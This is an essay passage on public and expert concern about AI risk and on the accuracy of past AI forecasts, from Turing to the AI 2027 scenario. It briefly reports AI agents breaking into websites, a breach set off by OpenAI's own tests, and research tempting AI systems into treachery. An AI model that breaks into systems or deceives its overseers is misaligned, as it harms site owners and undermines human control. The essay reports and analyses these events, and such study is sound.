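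Grace noticed that fears often become a sign of belonging to one political side, which lets people on that side express them without embarrassment. This had not happened with AI by October 2026. Both parties' voters were worried, and few respondents thought either party would handle AI better. That made agreement possible, but it also gave neither party much to gain by taking up the issue.

Many researchers favor slowing or pausing AI development. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in Cybernews' October survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) similarly reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping.

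Of Cybernews' respondents, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as concentrated power. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. According to Playtech, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. However, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good.

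More than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, so the median was probably a little below 10%. Aaron Scher of MIRI gave TVW a similar figure when he summarized the much larger AI Impacts surveys, though he was speaking of AI killing everyone. In 2021 Grace could already cite a median of 5% for a similarly bad outcome. If a 5% chance of destroying the world wasn't enough to make governments act in 2021, 10% may not be either.

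### Capability, incidents or famous people?

Attention to AI risk has come in bursts, and several possible causes were usually present at once.

| Period | New capability | Incident | Who spoke up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Modest progress | None | Hawking, Musk, Bostrom | Money for safety research |
| 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | None of comparable size | Hinton, who left Google; the heads of the main AI companies | Jump in US public concern; a summit in Britain; government institutes to test models |
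| July–December 2025 | First biology threshold; gold-level mathematics | AI-assisted espionage | Hinton and others, who called for a ban on superintelligence | A US order to limit regulation by the states |
| July–November 2026 | First Critical threshold; faster AI research | Break-ins by companies' own agents | Company employees and heads; Hinton; Christiano | Calls to slow down; a briefing for Congress; the first session on AI for EU leaders |

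Capability alone does not explain the pattern, because models were far more capable in 2025 than in 2015, yet the response was weaker. The responses in 2015 and 2023 did not require an incident, and an incident in 2025 was not enough to produce a similar one. In late 2025, people building or funding AI mostly did not join the warnings, although they had in the other three periods. Four episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Grace's view that a warning works best when a credible person stakes their reputation on it.

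Hinton left Google because he was impressed by what the models could do. The 1,171 employees gave the approaching automation of AI research as their reason and mentioned no incident, whereas NDTV connects the company heads' warnings in September to reports of agents breaking into websites. The public may therefore learn what AI can do mainly from insiders, who see it first. If so, attention depends on how freely those insiders can talk, and Anthropic's removal of METR's best evidence is a reason for concern.

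Vinge expected the final trigger to surprise even the people responsible. The July breach was a small example of this, since OpenAI's own tests set it off.

### Did anyone act?

Governments have acted on some of these worries, with mixed results. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before any of the incidents above. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Britain and the United States set up institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. Gradual concern led to these changes, not an alarming event.

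The US then partly reversed its response. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and President Trump signed executive orders to limit state regulation. TVW describes the federal approach in November 2026 as a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release. This is more than existed in 2022, but companies can withdraw. The Associated Press poll found that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

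Hinton briefed members of Congress privately in September. When asked how long they had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." The House then adjourned for the midterm elections, and NDTV Profit reported that serious regulation was stalled in the Senate.

On November 13 the EU's 27 leaders met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to AI. European Council president António Costa had invited Hinton to speak about society, security and international governance, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, to speak about making Europe more competitive. Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”: Godfather Of AI Takes 18-Month Warning To EU Leaders* (2026) reports that the leaders came mostly to talk about catching up with the United States and China. They already had a program meant to mobilize €200 billion for AI, but a dispute over the next EU budget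 had stalled the program's plan for seven giant computing centers. A quarrel about Ukraine peace talks could also take up much of the day.

Europe's leaders had therefore woken up in Davidson's sense before they woke up in Yudkowsky's. *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster NTV, reports that they did discuss international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, along with jobs and democracy. Hinton wants developers to prove to an independent body that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. No decision to require this was reported from the meeting.

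Costa said the leaders would return to AI on February 5, 2027, at Alden Biesen in Belgium, twelve weeks after Dublin. At the latest doubling time in METR's data, about 110 days, the time horizon of leading models grows by about 70% in twelve weeks and tenfold in a year, which is how long Hinton gave Congress.

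## How accurate have past timelines been?

Hinton's warning that Congress had about a year to act will be hard to verify. If Congress does nothing and life in 2028 looks much as it does now, he may have been wrong, or the point of no return may have passed unnoticed. Predictions of when AI will gain a particular capability are easier to check, and people have published them since the 1950s.

### How to score a date

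A common way to score a prediction is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines that event precisely enough to check and gives it about a 6% chance. The forecast scores 0.88 if powerful AI arrives in time and 0.004 if it doesn't. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but complains that it was imprecise and lacked intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

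A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, someone who gave it 1% and someone who gave it 20% will both have good scores. Telling them apart takes many forecasts, because events that a good forecaster considers 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. For each of five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Few people have forecast AI this way, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

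One missed median is also weak evidence. Suppose an early forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2026 and a late forecaster gives it 20%. If the year ends without AGI, the early forecaster had given that result a 50% chance and the late one 80%, so the evidence favors the late forecaster by only 1.6 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the late one a 62% chance. If the early forecaster's 90% date also passes without AGI, and the late forecaster had given AGI a 50% chance by then, the ratio rises to 5 to 1.

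This calculation is impossible when someone gives only a year. If a prediction is for AI "in about 2045", it is unclear whether 2050 would count as a success. Good's 1970 forecast was clearer because he allowed ten years either side of 1994, so anyone could call it wrong after 2004.

Until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. A forecast of 2100 may turn out to be seventy years too late, but nobody can know that yet. Any list of failed predictions will therefore make it look as if people always expect human-level AI too soon.

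### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions from 1950 onward, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They had reason to expect experts to do badly, because people tend to develop good judgment when they repeat similar tasks and soon find out whether they were right, and AI forecasters can do neither.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work ("grind") from progress that needs new ideas ("insight"). People are fairly good at predicting the results of grind, such as faster chips, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which takes insight. A forecaster who uses computing power to predict when AI will arrive therefore has to show that AI needs no new ideas, and many skip that step.

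Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, 62 of which they judged to come from experts. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these also clustered at about 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing distinguished the expert predictions from the amateur ones or from those that had already failed.

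Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs was a mistake. Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached their prediction, in which 62 entries were marked "expert authority". That label seems to have meant that the person relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who published the disputed Minsky quotation, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

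Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, called the error embarrassing but pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people who made them actually did.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
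| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, so the original conclusion was wrong, but nobody can yet say which group was most accurate. The AGI group's early dates, like those of company researchers, may partly reflect who joins the field.

The cluster of forecasts around twenty years held up better after the correction. It is suspicious because AI can't stay twenty years away forever, and because twenty years is convenient for forecasters. It is close enough to make their work sound important and far enough away that they may have retired before anyone checks the forecast.

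AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* re-analyzed the predictions after removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. With a few additions, this left 65 predictions. AI Impacts also dropped Armstrong's midpoint rule, which recorded "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" as dates fifty years apart. For each prediction, it instead recorded the latest year for which the person implied that AI was still unlikely to exist, and the earliest for which they implied it was likely. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively. This method can also mislead, since it records someone who says that AI will obviously exist before 3000 as predicting 3000.

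People who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people in surveys. The comparison is rough, but the gap would make sense if people with surprising views are keener to publish them. Readers who know about timelines mainly from quotations will therefore see a sample that leans early.

Muehlhauser also distrusted patterns in these data because 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working for MIRI collected the predictions, and most of the interviews appeared on a website MIRI created. The cluster of predictions around twenty years may partly reflect what one social circle believed.

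### Do people expect AI just before they die?

Some critics think forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Minsky's 1961 remark that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime" seems to fit it, and he died in 2016 without seeing that happen.

The data mostly don't support the law. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts instead tested whether older forecasters predicted much shorter waits, as you would expect if they wanted AI to arrive in their lifetimes. In its version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. The two tests aren't independent because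 they use mostly the same predictions, but they give little reason to dismiss a forecast as wishful thinking about death.

### How widespread was the early hype?

A better reason for doubt is that AI researchers have been badly wrong before. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their original sources to see how widespread their optimism had been.

He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, when Simon and Minsky made their best-known forecasts. According to Moravec, McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years. Researchers were optimistic partly because some of them thought chess contained the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered it would be most of the way to general intelligence.

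Few early researchers published a date, and later writers exaggerated predictions such as Simon's. By the mid-1970s, most researchers in the field had realized how hard the problem was.

Muehlhauser thinks, on mixed evidence, that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem. The boom is often cited instead as a second failed promise of human-level AI. Some expert systems worked, including one that configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, at which researchers warned their own field that expectations were too high.

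The record therefore contains one period when a few prominent people expected human-level AI much too soon, which is weaker grounds for doubt than a series of false alarms would be. The sample is also small, since AI Impacts had only six predictions from before 1980. All six predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time.

People at the time could have found good reasons to doubt the forecasts before the predicted dates passed. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI research for RAND. Muehlhauser expected to dislike it but found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely answered it, and they often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus succeeded by examining how the programs worked, and doing the same today is more useful than pointing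 out that Simon was wrong in 1960.

### Experts who expected too little

Shorter-term forecasts can fail in either direction, and many recent ones have been too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

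Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched the best of five teams. The participants had estimated that this capability would multiply the risk by five, and most of their forecasts for when it would arrive were more than five years too late.

If 1% a year is the threshold for a serious risk, the experts' answers implied that AI had helped push this risk past the threshold before they expected AI to be able to. That doesn't necessarily mean the real risk is 1.5%. Experts who learned how soon AI had passed the test might decide that the test measured less than they had thought, and troubleshooting on paper still falls short of growing a virus. The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In a related scenario where AI enabled half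 of non-experts to make influenza virus, they estimated that secure models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

The institute's LEAP panel also underestimated AI progress in programming. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard coding problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

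A reader pointed out that this score meant solving five problems out of 15. On a test that short, 14% is about two problems, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was three problems too low. The earlier leading models had solved only one problem each but three between them, so the gain was real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

This was only one small test, but other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The panel expected time horizons to grow more slowly than METR has measured, and an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests. By spring 2026, both groups on the panel had raised their estimates of AI's impact, according to the institute.

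Forecasters who follow AI most closely can overestimate its progress. In one survey, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the end of 2025. The best result was 81%, but respondents also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one person's prediction of a 75% score that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models, scored 37%.

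### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader extracted 35 predictions from its first three years and graded their accuracy.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
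| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). This stops a forecaster from getting a high score by predicting the obvious. All the wrong predictions were at least somewhat speculative. Another person might get different totals, since the reader spent about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after consulting Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

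Kokotajlo was right that companies would soon earn back the cost of training their models, and nearly right about how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. He expected chatbots to lead to models that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to teams of AI agents. He also correctly predicted that by 2025 researchers would set up artificial situations that tempt AI systems into treachery, and that people would argue about what the results meant.

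Some developments came earlier than he expected. He predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

Daniel Kokotajlo's least accurate predictions were about society. He had expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps. When Collier (2026) asked him about this in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he accepted that he had probably been wrong, though he thought the effect of covert propaganda was hard to measure. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* also found his technical predictions more accurate than his social ones. This matters for risk estimates because when most harms occur depends on how people use AI as well as on its capabilities.

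There is also a selection effect, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and this essay is famous partly because it turned out well. Kokotajlo mentions Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in the 2000s was predicting AGI for the late 2020s, but also says Dario Amodei had expected AGI to exist by now. A good record over three years is a reason to take Kokotajlo's later work seriously, but he told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological change and is probably harder to get right.

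### Grading *AI 2027*

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that detail makes a scenario more useful for working out what might happen but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. A fairer test is whether events are moving in the predicted direction, and how fast.

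The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The project later raised the figure to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, although the leading US companies were much closer together than in the scenario.

| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
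| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two results because the team's original published graph contained an error. Progress was on schedule when measured against the curve the team's model should have produced. The overall figure also depends on how the team averaged its results. Counting all 15 numerical predictions separately gives a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the team averaged by category.

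In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project members calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected computing and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Without that adjustment, the same calculation at 75% of the pace gives August 2027 to December 2028.

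The AI 2027 team was grading its own predictions, but *Checking in on AI-2027*, by someone outside the project, reached a similar conclusion about the early months. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. In November 2026, however, the team estimated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, based on how much AI was speeding up research. That measure had been the furthest behind in February.

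Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. In mid-2026, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. The scorecard also listed in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the criteria later.

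### The main forecasts so far

| Forecast | Event and date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers often pass as human in a five-minute conversation by about 2000 | Failed |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion by 1967 | Failed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1980 | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion in 1978 | Failed |
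| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Failed, but he claimed only better than even odds |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Adult human-level machines by 1992 (27%), by 2022 (another 32%) or later (42%) | Borne out for the 42%, failed for the others |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Probably failed, though "means" is vague |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open until the end of 2030 |
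| Bostrom, 1998 | A supercomputer matches Moravec's figure for the brain between 2004 and 2008 | Borne out by 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer does the same before 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI affordable by about 2050 | Open, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 | 19 borne out, 7 failed, 9 unclear |
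| Metaculus, December 2024 | Weakly general AI by December 2026 | Likely to miss; the median is now in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts | AI matches top virologists on a test after 2030 | Failed; it happened by April 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP panel | 33% on hard coding problems by the end of 2030 | Failed; it happened almost five years early |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Open |

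If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2029, it will fall within the window Vinge gave 36 years earlier, but his other forecast will have been several years too early.

Every row is about a capability, because hardly anyone has made a checkable forecast of harm. One person in *2025 in AI predictions* expected an AI incident in 2025 that would kill hundreds of people or cost billions, and the list marks this as probably false. Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to test even when they include probabilities. If the biology experts' figure of 1.5% a year is right, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86%. If the true figure is 0.3%, the chance is 97%, so ten years without one would do little to show which figure is right.
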